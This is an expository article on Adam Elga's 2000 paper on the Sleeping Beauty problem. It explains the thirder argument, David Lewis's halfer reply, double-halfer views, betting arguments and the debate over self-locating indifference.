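# Adam Elga's "Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem" (2000)

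## The Sleeping Beauty experiment and where it came from

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and rational belief. Researchers put a woman to sleep and then wake her briefly, once if a fair coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails. A drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads? Some people answer 1/2 and others 1/3.

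The philosopher Adam Elga presented the puzzle to other philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), a five-page article in *Analysis*, and argued that the answer is 1/3. In 2017, the mathematician Peter Winkler estimated in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* that about a hundred articles had followed, and wrote that nearly everyone who discusses the problem has a strong opinion about the answer.

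The puzzle is still debated because Beauty, as the literature calls the sleeper, is unsure both how the coin landed, which is a fact about the world, and which waking this is, which is a matter of her own position in the world. Philosophers developed the usual rules for changing one's beliefs for facts about the world. The puzzle tests how those rules apply when a person has also lost track of the time.

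### The experiment

Elga's statement of the problem is shorter than the version most people know, and he makes the reader the sleeper. Researchers will put you to sleep for two days. They will wake you once if a fair coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails. Each time, they will then give you a drug that sends you back to sleep and erases your memory of having been awake. You know all of this beforehand. When you first wake, how strongly should you believe that the coin landed Heads?

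A footnote specifies that the drug returns the sleeper's beliefs to the state they were in just before the experiment began. Elga adds that the problem doesn't require a real drug, only that the sleeper believes the set-up is as he describes. The question concerns her first waking, but she cannot tell that it is the first, so whatever she ought to think then, she ought to think at any waking.

There are no days of the week in any of this. Monday and Tuesday enter only in the second part of the article, where Elga supposes, for the sake of his argument, that the first waking happens on Monday and the second, if there is one, on Tuesday. That leaves Beauty with three situations she might be in when she wakes:

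- H1: Monday, in a run where the coin lands Heads
- T1: Monday, in a run where it lands Tails
- T2: Tuesday, in a run where it lands Tails

The fuller story, in which the researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and let her go on Wednesday, comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who defended the answer 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga.

### Credence and self-location

The debate runs on a small technical vocabulary. A *credence* is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who knows that a coin is fair will ordinarily have credence 1/2 that it will land Heads. A *conditional credence* is credence in one thing on the supposition of another:

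P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

*Conditionalization* is the standard rule for learning. When a person learns B, her new credence in A should equal her old P(A | B), which is her credence in A on the supposition that B is true. For a fair die, her credence in a six on the supposition that the number is even is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. So if she learns that the die landed on an even number, her credence in a six should rise from 1/6 to 1/3.

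*Self-locating belief* is belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces it with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

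Lewis gave a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and there are no further facts about the world for them to learn that could help. Lewis's solution was to spread credence over *centred worlds*. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and a centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time in it marked as "me, now". The gods live in the same possible world, but at any given moment there are two centred worlds to consider, one with each god marked.

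Beauty's situation has the same structure, with times in place of gods. H1 and T1 differ in how the coin landed, so they belong to different possible worlds. T1 and T2 belong to the same world, in which the coin lands Tails and the researchers wake her twice, and they differ only in which waking is happening now.

### Two quick answers

Elga gives two short answers and introduces each with an "of course!". One is that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2. Before she went to sleep, she was certain that the coin was fair, so her credence in Heads was 1/2. She also knew that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new when she does and has no reason to change her credence.

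The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, the coin would land Heads about fifty times, giving about fifty wakings, and Tails about fifty times, giving about a hundred. About a third of all wakings would be Heads-wakings, so at any particular waking Beauty should have credence 1/3 that it is one of them. Elga adds that this reasoning still applies when the researchers run the experiment only once.

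Neither side has refuted the other. Those who favour 1/2 (halfers) can accept every number in the long-run argument but object to counting wakings. They say that half of the *tosses* land Heads and that the question was about the toss. Winkler thinks this reply is weaker if Beauty is asked for her credence that it is Tuesday, since that question is about the waking and it seems natural to answer it by counting wakings. Those who favour 1/3 (thirders) have to explain how a rational person who foresaw her waking can wake up with a different opinion about a coin, which the halfer's argument assumes cannot happen. Elga accepts that Beauty gains no information about which possible world she is in, but holds that her credence should change anyway.

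### Why bets do not settle the matter

If credences are supposed to guide action, one way to choose between the two answers is to ask which credence makes Beauty bet well. In Winkler's version of the thirders' argument, the researchers offer Beauty a bet at each waking that costs her $3 if the coin landed Heads and pays her $2 if it landed Tails. A thirder values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of about 33 cents, and accepts. A halfer values it at 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3, a loss of 50 cents, and refuses. Accepting is the better policy, because Beauty wakes twice on Tails and so ends up $4 ahead, while on Heads she loses only $3.

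The halfer has a way out, because that sum ignores the fact that on Tails the bet comes round twice. Beauty is in the same state of mind both times and can expect to make the same choice both times. Suppose that at every waking the researchers offer her a bet on Tails that wins $1 or loses $2. For a thirder who counts each bet singly, it breaks even. It also breaks even for a halfer who expects to choose alike at both wakings, since she sees an even chance of losing $2 once or winning $1 twice. The full set of combinations looks like this:

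| Credence in Heads | Counting each bet singly | Expecting the same choice at both wakings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $2 = $0 | 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $2 = +$0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $2 = −$0.50 | 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $2 = $0 |

The bet breaks even over many runs of the experiment. Two of the four combinations of credence and way of counting correctly predict this, but they use different credences. Beauty's betting therefore shows only that her credence fits her way of counting. We can't tell from it which credence is correct without first settling how she ought to count.

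That is itself contested. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what her act causes, and accepting a bet now does not cause Beauty to accept one at another waking. Under *evidential decision theory*, she can also treat her present choice as a sign of what she does at the other waking. According to Winkler, the philosopher Rachel Briggs argued that causal decision theorists should therefore be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

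In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructed a Dutch book for a variant of the problem. A Dutch book is a series of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Conitzer argued that evidential decision theorists accept these bets whether or not they are halfers. If that is right, evidential decision theory does not give halfers a good way out. But because the argument applies regardless of a person's credence in Heads, it seems to me to be more about choice than about the coin, and it does not establish 1/3. Winkler reports that Conitzer has also shown that thirders play perfectly in games where the payoffs from separate wakings are added together, but that Conitzer still does not regard the problem as conclusively settled.

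### The problem before 2000

Arnold Zuboff, an American philosopher who taught at University College London, devised examples of this kind in the mid-1980s, years before Elga's paper. In his versions, which span a large number of days, the sleeper wakes every day on one result of the coin toss and on a single randomly chosen day on the other. Elga credits the name "Sleeping Beauty" to Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Elga then worked. He adds in the same footnote, the paper's first, that Stalnaker first learned of such examples from unpublished work by Zuboff.

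Zuboff (1990) published a related example in *One Self*, where he used a game in an enormous hotel to defend the thesis that all conscious experience belongs to a single subject. Each of the hotel's countless rooms holds a drugged sleeper. For each sleeper, the organisers toss a coin 75 times, and they wake that sleeper only if the tosses match a pattern fixed in advance. In an easier version of the game, they wake everybody. Zuboff argues that if you wake up and have to guess which game the organisers played, you should conclude that it was overwhelmingly more likely to be the easy one, because your waking was certain in the easy game and almost impossible in the hard one. An outside observer can't draw this inference if the organisers always take him to the room of someone who is awake.

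The hotel and Sleeping Beauty share the idea that a person can reason from her own waking to the result of a coin toss. Beauty's case is more awkward because she was bound to wake whichever way the coin fell. Waking gives a hotel sleeper new information, because she would probably never have woken in the hard game.

Game theorists arrived at the structure another way, by studying decision makers who forget. The main example in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) is an absentminded driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, but who cannot tell the two exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. Getting home is worth 4 to him, taking the first exit 0, and staying at a motel at the end of the road 1. Planning the trip in a bar, he sees that it is best never to exit, and settles for the motel. When he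 reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be either one and calculates that exiting now has an expected value of 2. He wants to change his plan, though he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same.

Piccione and Rubinstein needed a rule for what the forgetful person should believe in such cases, and the candidate rules give different answers in their Example 5. Chance picks left or right with equal probability. After left, the decision maker faces a choice once. After right, he faces the same choice, and faces it again if he carries on. He cannot tell the three occasions apart. If left stands for Heads and right for Tails, this has the same structure as Beauty's situation. Their main rule sets the credence in each occasion equal to its long-run share of all the occasions, which gives 1/3 to each. An alternative rule keeps 1/2 for left and divides the remaining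 half equally between the two occasions on the right, giving 1/4 to each.

They adopted the 1/3 rule for the rest of the paper, but called the 1/2 rule reasonable as well and wrote that they had no "firm view" about which was right. They pointed out that the 1/2 rule exposes its user to a sort of money pump. If he is offered a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the left and loses $1 if he is not, he will accept every time, which gives him an even chance of gaining $1.10 or losing $2. This is the betting argument again, and it has the same gap, because a halfer who foresees the second bet will calculate an expected loss of 45 cents overall and decline.

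Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argued for 1/3 in *The Forgetful Passenger*, a four-page note in the same volume of *Games and Economic Behavior*. They imagined a passenger in a car that he does not control. At each of two intersections, X and then Y, the car turns off with probability 1/2, and if it passes both it reaches a destination C. The passenger cannot tell X from Y. At the start his probability of reaching C is 1/4. When he gets to X, as he knew he would, it becomes 1/3. He knows only that he is at X or Y, and the car always reaches X but reaches Y half the time, so he gives X probability 2/3 and Y probability 1/3. The chance of reaching C is 1/4 from X and 1/2 from Y, so the weighted average is 1/3.

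To explain this, the three economists introduce a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches C. Buying one at the start has an expected loss of $5, but buying one at every intersection has an expected gain of $5, because the passenger holds two tickets whenever he wins. The fair price at an intersection is $33⅓, which matches a probability of 1/3. The same method works for Beauty. If she buys a ticket at each waking, and each ticket pays $1 if the coin landed Heads, she buys one winner on Heads and two losers on Tails, so she breaks even at a price of one third of a dollar.

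In 1999, Elga presented an earlier version of his paper at a conference at Brown University, and readers of rec.puzzles, a discussion group on the pre-web network Usenet, argued at length about the problem under the name Sleeping Beauty. Winkler says Elga extracted the problem from Example 5, but Elga writes only that it appears there.

Both 1/3 and the main considerations in its favour were thus already in print. Elga added a new argument for it, which, as he points out, does not depend on betting as that of Aumann and his colleagues does. The difference matters because a halfer can match the thirder's bets by counting them differently. A halfer would also reject the passenger's direct calculation, because its first step repeats the long-run argument by weighting X and Y by how often the car passes through them. Elga begins with two things that Beauty might learn after waking, that the coin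 landed Tails or that it is Monday, and asks what she ought to believe in each case.

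## Elga's argument for one third, step by step

When Beauty wakes, she is certain that she is in exactly one of three situations: H1 (Heads and Monday), T1 (Tails and Monday) or T2 (Tails and Tuesday). P stands for the credences she ought to have at that moment. The coin lands Heads only in H1, so her credence in Heads should be P(H1). Elga argues first that P(T1) = P(T2), and then that P(H1) = P(T1). The three credences are therefore equal, and since they must add up to 1, each is 1/3.

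### If Beauty learned that the coin landed Tails

Suppose that after Beauty wakes, someone tells her that the coin landed Tails. This rules out H1 and leaves T1 and T2. The two wakings feel exactly alike to her and belong to the same possible world, so Elga concludes that she should divide her credence equally between them, with 1/2 in each.

That is what she should believe after hearing about the toss, but the problem is about what she should believe before. Elga gets from one to the other by conditionalization. Her credence in T1 after learning Tails should equal the conditional credence she already had, so

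P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T1) / (P(T1) + P(T2)) = 1/2

and this holds only if P(T1) = P(T2).

This step relies on *restricted indifference*, the rule that situations which feel the same and lie in the same possible world deserve equal credence. The restriction to one possible world is essential because H1 feels just like T1 and T2. Without it, Beauty could give each of the three 1/3 straight away and skip the rest of the argument. Lewis explained in a footnote to his reply that this shortcut is wrong because it would give 1/3 to each situation even if the coin were biased 999 to 1 towards Heads. Beauty would then wake up with credence 2/3 that the coin lands Tails, although she knows the chance of Tails is only 1 in 1,000.

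The shortcut fails because H1 and T1 lie in different possible worlds, and Beauty knows the chance of each coin result, which bears on how likely those worlds are. Knowing these chances doesn't help her choose between T1 and T2, which are in the same world.

### When the researchers toss the coin

Before comparing H1 with T1, Elga argues, and Lewis agrees, that Beauty's credence in Heads should not depend on when the researchers toss the coin. They need the result only to decide whether to wake her a second time, so they could toss the coin before the first waking or after she goes back to sleep on Monday. The schedule of wakings and everything she experiences are the same either way. Elga then supposes that the researchers toss the coin after the Monday waking and that Beauty knows this.

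When Beauty wakes, she can't tell whether the coin toss has happened. If she is in H1 or T1, it hasn't happened yet, and if she is in T2, the coin has already landed Tails. Once she knows that it is Monday, she knows that the toss is still to come.

### If Beauty learned that it is Monday

If Beauty learns that it is Monday, instead of learning the result of the toss, she can rule out T2, which leaves H1 and T1. Her credence in H1 is then her credence that a fair coin the researchers are about to toss will land Heads. Elga says that this credence should be 1/2, a claim known as the Monday premise, which Lewis rejects. The researchers will wake her again the next day only if the coin lands Tails, but Elga regards that as irrelevant to how it will land.

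Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, reads the premise as an application of Lewis's Principal Principle. Under this principle, someone who is certain of the chance of an outcome should have a credence in it equal to that chance, unless she has evidence about how the chance process came out. If nobody has tossed the coin yet, it is hard to see how Beauty could have such evidence.

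Elga then conditionalizes again:

P(H1 | H1 or T1) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = 1/2

So P(H1) = P(T1). Since P(T1) = P(T2) as well, P(H1) = 1/3.

### The role of conditionalization

Both comparisons assume conditionalization, which is known to have problems with self-locating beliefs because a person who follows it never loses a certainty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a professor is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon, and conditionalization gives him no way to give up that belief when noon arrives. For the same reason, the rule can't update Beauty's beliefs from Sunday, when she is certain that it is Sunday, to her waking on Monday.

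Elga applies conditionalization only to the short period between Beauty's waking and her learning the day or the result of the coin toss. During that period she gains certainties about the day and the coin but doesn't lose any, which is the kind of case the rule was made for. Some double halfers deny that it applies even here.

Weatherson (2013), in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*, discusses an objection from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that if someone might tell Beauty what day it is, her two wakings may no longer be indistinguishable, and then the indifference step fails. Weatherson isn't sure that Halpern is right, but he shows how to avoid the problem by leaving out the announcement. When Beauty wakes, she already knows that if it is Monday, the chance of Heads is 1/2. He argues that, by the Principal Principle, her credence in Heads, conditional on its being Monday, should therefore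 be 1/2.

Put this way, comparing H1 and T1 no longer requires conditionalization. But it does require the Principal Principle to apply to a mere supposition about the day, which a double halfer can also reject.

### How much each step contributes

The Monday premise does most of the work. To see this, leave indifference out and write q for P(T2), Beauty's credence that it is Tuesday. H1 and T1 share the remaining 1 − q, and by the Monday premise they share it equally, so

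P(H1) = (1 − q) / 2

This is 1/2 if q is 0 and less than 1/2 if q is anything more. Beauty can't rule out Tuesday when she wakes, so q is above 0. Anyone who accepts the Monday premise and conditionalization has therefore already given up the answer 1/2. Indifference only fixes how far below 1/2 the credence should be, as these examples show:

| Credence that it is Monday, if she learned Tails | P(T2) | P(Heads) |
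|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| 3/5 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 (restricted indifference) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/5 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| 1/5 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Titelbaum also concludes that Beauty's credence in Heads must fall when she wakes, but he uses neither indifference nor the Principal Principle. He compares Sunday night with Monday night, after the researchers have told her the day. She knows the day at both times, so she can replace "today" in any of her beliefs with the name of the day, which leaves her with beliefs about the world. She has learned nothing about the world in between, so her credence in Heads should be the same on Monday night as on Sunday. On Monday morning it should be lower than on Monday night, because she must still allow that it might be Tuesday, when Heads is impossible. Her credence on waking should therefore be lower than it was on Sunday.

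A halfer therefore gains little by disputing indifference, which Lewis accepts. But Elga's argument does depend on it for the exact figure of 1/3.

### Elga's later defence of indifference

In the 2000 paper, Elga gives only a sentence or so in support of restricted indifference. He argues for it at length in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in his battle station on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. It tells him that the Force has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battle station, where its experiences match his at every moment. The Force will torture the duplicate if the duplicate doesn't surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now have credence 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and that he ought to surrender.

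An easier case in the same paper is almost identical to Beauty's situation after she learns that the coin landed Tails. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He wakes briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he has forgotten the first waking. He knows that he won't remember an earlier waking at either time, so he can't work out the time from having no such memory.

This makes it plausible that O'Leary should be unsure, but not that he should be exactly 50% sure. To get the exact figure, Elga brings in a coin. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and they also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing Heads and no effect on the duplication. Al wakes up not knowing whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga makes two claims about his conditional credences:

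- On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in Heads should be 10%.
- On the supposition that *either* he is Al and the coin landed Heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed Tails, his credence in Heads should also be 10%.

If both claims are true, "Tails and I am Al" and "Tails and I am the duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "Heads and I am Al", so they are equally likely. Because the coin toss is independent of who he is, Al should have credence 1/2 that he is Al.

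Elga accepts that the claim about the either-or supposition is controversial, and supports it with a variant of the case. The researchers wake only Al if the coin landed Heads and only the duplicate if it landed Tails, and put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes knows that the either-or supposition is true. According to Elga, he has neither gained nor lost information about the toss, so his credence in Heads should stay at 10%. If he instead trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude with relief that he had survived, and he would conclude this whether he was Al or the duplicate.

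Elga is uneasy that, under the principle, the Earth's fate might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battle station with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own.

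### Objections to indifference

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that the argument about the coma is circular. Suppose Al's credence that he is Al is 0.9 rather than 1/2. His credence that he is Al and the coin landed Heads is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and his credence that he is the duplicate and it landed Tails is 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.09. If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in Heads should jump from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he started with credence 1/2 that he is Al, which is what Elga set out to prove.

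Azhar and colleagues think indifference is a reasonable default when a person has no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. They deny only that Elga has derived indifference. Their calculation is correct, but it shows only that Elga's claim about the coma holds if indifference does, and vice versa. Someone who finds the claim about the coma more obvious than indifference could still learn something from Elga's argument.

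Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doesn't accept indifference even as a default. He thinks Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has a good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same exact probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to assign an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. For Weatherson, the question of which duplicate you are is more like the nuclear attack. You should treat the possibilities alike, but you can do that by giving each the same *range* of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1.

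Weatherson makes a similar reply to the coma argument. Suppose that Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to bet on, and that Jane, who knows nothing about horses, then hears that Mack has won. Before hearing this, she could give each number a credence of 1/6. Now the number rolled has to match the winning horse, and she has no idea which horse that is. Similarly, when Al wakes, the result of the toss depends on who he is, so it becomes as uncertain as his identity. Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence in Heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it unchanged.

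Weatherson's other main objection involves infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number. By indifference, a person who may be any of them should give every number the same credence, which can only be 0. But she is certain that she has some number, so her credences violate *countable additivity*, the axiom that the probability that one of a countable list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

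The infinite case is a problem for the general principle but doesn't directly apply to Beauty, who wakes at most twice. The objection about uncertainty does apply to her. If her credence that it is Monday, supposing Tails, should be a range from 0.4 to 0.6, then by the Monday premise her credence in Heads should be a range from 2/7 to 3/8. Her answer would no longer be exact, but the whole range would be below 1/2. Her credence in Heads would reach 1/2 only if she allowed the full range from 0 to 1 for Monday, supposing Tails.

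Philosophers still disagree about the indifference principle. Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), defends a more precise version of it, while Adlam, in *Against Self-Location* (2024), argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling. Part of the difficulty comes from cosmology. If the universe contains enough Boltzmann brains, brains that form by random fluctuation, complete with false memories, a person who applies the principle may have to conclude that she is probably one of them. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (2026), examine views that allow a bias against such possibilities. They find that this bias creates its own puzzles, including some about deference to chance, which the Monday premise relies on.

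### Biased coins and more wakings

Elga's reasoning also works for other coins and other numbers of wakings. Let b be the chance of Heads, and suppose that the researchers wake Beauty once on Heads and N times on Tails. If she learned that this was her first waking, her credence in Heads should be b, so P(H1) and P(T1) are in the ratio b to 1 − b. By indifference, each of the other Tails-wakings is as likely as T1, so the N of them together stand to H1 as N(1 − b) to b. This gives

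P(Heads) = b / (b + N(1 − b))

With a fair coin, Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3 if Tails leads to two wakings, as before, and 1/10 if it leads to nine. For a coin biased 999 to 1 towards Heads, with two Tails-wakings, b = 0.999 and N = 2, so her credence in Heads should be 0.999/1.001, or about 0.998. Restricted indifference therefore avoids the absurd result that Lewis derived from unrestricted indifference.

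Jacob Ross stated the rule in a still more general form, which he called the Generalised Thirder Principle. For any number of possible outcomes, Beauty's credence in each should be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it happens. Ross showed that this principle can conflict with countable additivity. Suppose the researchers toss a fair coin until it lands Heads. They wake Beauty twice if this takes one toss, four times if it takes two, eight times if it takes three, and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so chance times wakings is always 1. Beauty would therefore have to spread her credence equally over infinitely many outcomes. Weatherson found the same problem with infinitely many duplicates.

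In the 2013 paper, Weatherson looks for an argument for 1/3 that avoids that consequence. He keeps P(H1) = P(T1) but replaces indifference with a comparison of H1 and T2. He says that once the experiment is over, Beauty's credence in Heads should plausibly be back at 1/2. She now knows that her last waking was on Monday if the coin landed Heads and on Tuesday if it landed Tails. Weatherson argues that this is the only relevant thing she has learned since that waking. So her credence in Heads during that waking, on the supposition that it was her last, should also have been 1/2, which means that P(H1) = P(T2). Together with P(H1) = P(T1), this makes all three situations equally likely again.

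If the researchers wake Beauty three times on Tails, the general formula gives 1/4 for Heads. Weatherson's two comparisons require only that Heads, the first Tails-waking and the last Tails-waking be equally likely, so she could have credence 1/5 in each of those and 2/5 in the Tails-waking on Tuesday. He avoids Ross's principle, but as a result he allows her to think that, given Tails, Tuesday is twice as likely as Monday or Wednesday, even though all three wakings feel the same.

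## David Lewis's case for one half and the replies to it

David Lewis replied in *Analysis* a year after Elga's paper, and he accepts most of Elga's argument. He accepts restricted indifference, the irrelevance of the time of the toss, and the claim that Beauty should conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday. He also agrees that when she wakes she learns nothing new about which possible world she is in, only that she is now in H1, T1 or T2.

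Elga then adds the Monday premise, which Lewis rejects. Lewis adds a premise that Elga rejects: only new relevant evidence should change a credence, and learning "I am in H1, T1 or T2" is not relevant to how the coin lands.

### How Lewis reaches his figures

If waking gives Beauty no relevant evidence, she should keep her Sunday credence in Heads, so P(H1) = 1/2. T1 and T2 share the other half equally, which gives each of them 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2 and conditionalizes:

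P(H1 | H1 or T1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Lewis's conclusion that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 2/3 once she learns it is Monday contradicts Elga's premise that it should be 1/2. Elga's conclusion contradicts Lewis's premise, because Beauty's credence falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking without any evidence that Lewis would count as relevant. Since they agree on everything else, neither argument can persuade someone who starts from the other's premise. They even agree that learning it is Monday raises her credence in Heads by 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2 for Elga and from 1/2 to 2/3 for Lewis.

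### Monday as evidence about the future

Suppose the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. On Lewis's view, once Beauty knows it is Monday, she should be twice as confident of Heads as of Tails, although she knows the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. This seems to violate Lewis's own Principal Principle. But Lewis appeals to the principle's exception for *inadmissible evidence*, his term for evidence about the outcome itself.

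Lewis gives the example of a prophet whose record is so good that we have to take seriously that he might get news from the future. If this prophet advises you to be more confident of an outcome than its known chance warrants, Lewis thinks you should follow the advice. He holds that Beauty is in a similar position when someone tells her it is Monday, because she gets evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it".

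Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, points out that Lewis's theory of chance gives this some support. Lewis thought of chances as a concise summary of the pattern of events in the world. That summary leaves out where a person is in the world, so it needn't capture everything she can learn from her location.

But Bostrom uses the same reasoning to challenge Lewis's own premise. Suppose the researchers toss the coin just before the first waking. When Beauty wakes, she learns that she is now in the period after the toss. This is also self-locating evidence about the future, namely that she is in it. Lewis treats the news that it is Monday as relevant and the news that the experiment is under way as irrelevant, and Bostrom finds no argument for treating them differently.

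The comparison with the prophet has another weakness. We trust a prophet because his advice matches what happens. If the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times and always told Beauty when it was Monday, Heads would follow about fifty of those announcements, not sixty-seven. Counting tosses instead of wakings doesn't help the halfer here, because each toss has exactly one Monday waking.

The difficulty grows with the number of wakings. If the researchers wake Beauty N times on Tails, Lewis gives each Tails-waking a credence of 1/(2N). After the Monday news, her credence in Heads should be

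(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2N)) = N / (N + 1)

For ten wakings this is 10/11. For a million it is about 0.999999, and the researchers may still have the coin in their hands.

Bostrom illustrates this with a bet. On Monday, the researchers offer Beauty a wager on ten tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land Heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000, and they keep waking her, without her memories, for a million days. The chance of ten Heads is 1 in 1,024. Yet by Bostrom's calculation, a follower of Lewis who knows that it is Monday should have a credence of 99.8% in ten Heads and expect to gain about $800 from the bet, which Bostrom thinks it would be crazy to accept.

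Elga's view has the opposite problem, because it makes Beauty almost certain of Tails when she wakes. Thirders can at least say that she doesn't yet know the day, and that on nearly all the days it might be, she wakes only if the coin landed Tails. Bostrom finds this near certainty unacceptable too.

### Double halfers

Double halfers avoid both extremes. With N wakings on Tails, the three views give these credences in Heads:

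| View | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/(N + 1) | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | N/(N + 1) |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The double halfer position conflicts with conditionalization. If Beauty's credences on waking are 1/2 in Heads and Monday, 1/4 in Tails and Monday, and 1/4 in Tails and Tuesday, then her credence in Heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3. A double halfer has to explain why Beauty shouldn't raise her credence in Heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

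Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, denies that purely self-locating evidence should shift credence from one possible world to another. Under his rule, *compartmentalized conditionalization*, Beauty first divides her credence among possible worlds, and she changes that division only when her evidence rules out a whole world. She then divides each world's share among the situations she might be in within that world. Learning that it is Monday rules out T2 but not the Tails world, which also contains T1. T2's share therefore goes to T1, raising her credence in T1 to 1/2, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

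Meacham argues that the principles he attributes to Elga and Lewis let the number of situations you might be in, on its own, change your opinion about the world. Suppose you give a little credence to the hypothesis that someone is constantly making brains in vats whose experiences match yours. On Elga's principles, each new batch raises your credence in the hypothesis until you are almost certain of it. On Lewis's, making the brains has no effect but destroying them lowers your credence, so if an enemy made and destroyed enough of them while you watched, you would end up disbelieving what you saw.

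Meacham's rule has odd results of its own. Suppose that on Tails the researchers put Beauty in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday, and that on Heads they toss a second coin to choose the colour of her Monday room. If she wakes to black walls, she rules out the half of the Heads-worlds in which her room is white, but no Tails-worlds, because they all include a black room. Her credence in Heads drops to 1/3, as it would if she saw white walls. Meacham raises this case himself and replies that his rule leads to strange beliefs about the world only for people in contrived situations, while Elga's principles do so for people like us.

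Bostrom reaches the same two answers but says that he keeps conditionalization. He rejects only the assumption that what Beauty learns is "H1 or T1". He takes H1 and T1 to be situations in which she doesn't know what day it is. Once someone tells her the day, she is in neither of them, so her earlier conditional credence of 2/3 no longer determines what she should believe. In Bostrom's view, the usual rule works only when moving from the earlier moment to the later one makes no difference to the question at hand. It ordinarily makes none, but he thinks it does here.

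Since all learning takes a person from one moment to a later one, Bostrom needs some way to recognise the exceptions. He makes one here because it avoids the bad consequences of the other two views, but that reason gives little help in deciding other cases. His model also makes Beauty's credence depend on how often the researchers repeat the experiment. If they run it once, her credence on waking that the coin landed Heads in the current run should be 1/2. If they run it twice and she can't tell the runs apart, it should be 5/12, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows.

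### Whether waking is evidence

Other critics attack Lewis's claim that waking is irrelevant to the toss. Cian Dorr did so in 2002 with a variant of the story, which Bradley quotes and then disputes in *Sleeping Beauty* (2003). In Dorr's variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both days whichever way the coin lands. They give her the usual drug if it lands Tails, but if it lands Heads they give her a weaker one that holds back her memories of Monday for only the first minute after she wakes on Tuesday.

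In that first minute there are four possibilities: H1, T1, T2 and H2 (Heads and Tuesday). Dorr gives each credence 1/4. If the minute passes and no memories return, Beauty can rule out H2. Nothing favours any one of the other three, so her credence in each rises to 1/3. Dorr argues that she is now in the same position as the original Beauty, and that a minute's delay in ruling out H2 shouldn't matter.

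Bradley accepts all the figures for the variant but denies that they apply to the original problem. In the variant, Beauty might have remembered Monday and become certain of Heads, so her not remembering it is evidence against Heads. In the original problem, she could never find out that she is in H2, because she would be asleep. Bradley concludes that her not finding this out gives her no evidence against Heads.

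Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, answers Bradley with a variant that keeps this feature of the original. Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows that she is dreaming, early on both Monday and Tuesday. The researchers then wake her on the usual schedule, so if she is in H2, she sleeps on and never finds out that she is.

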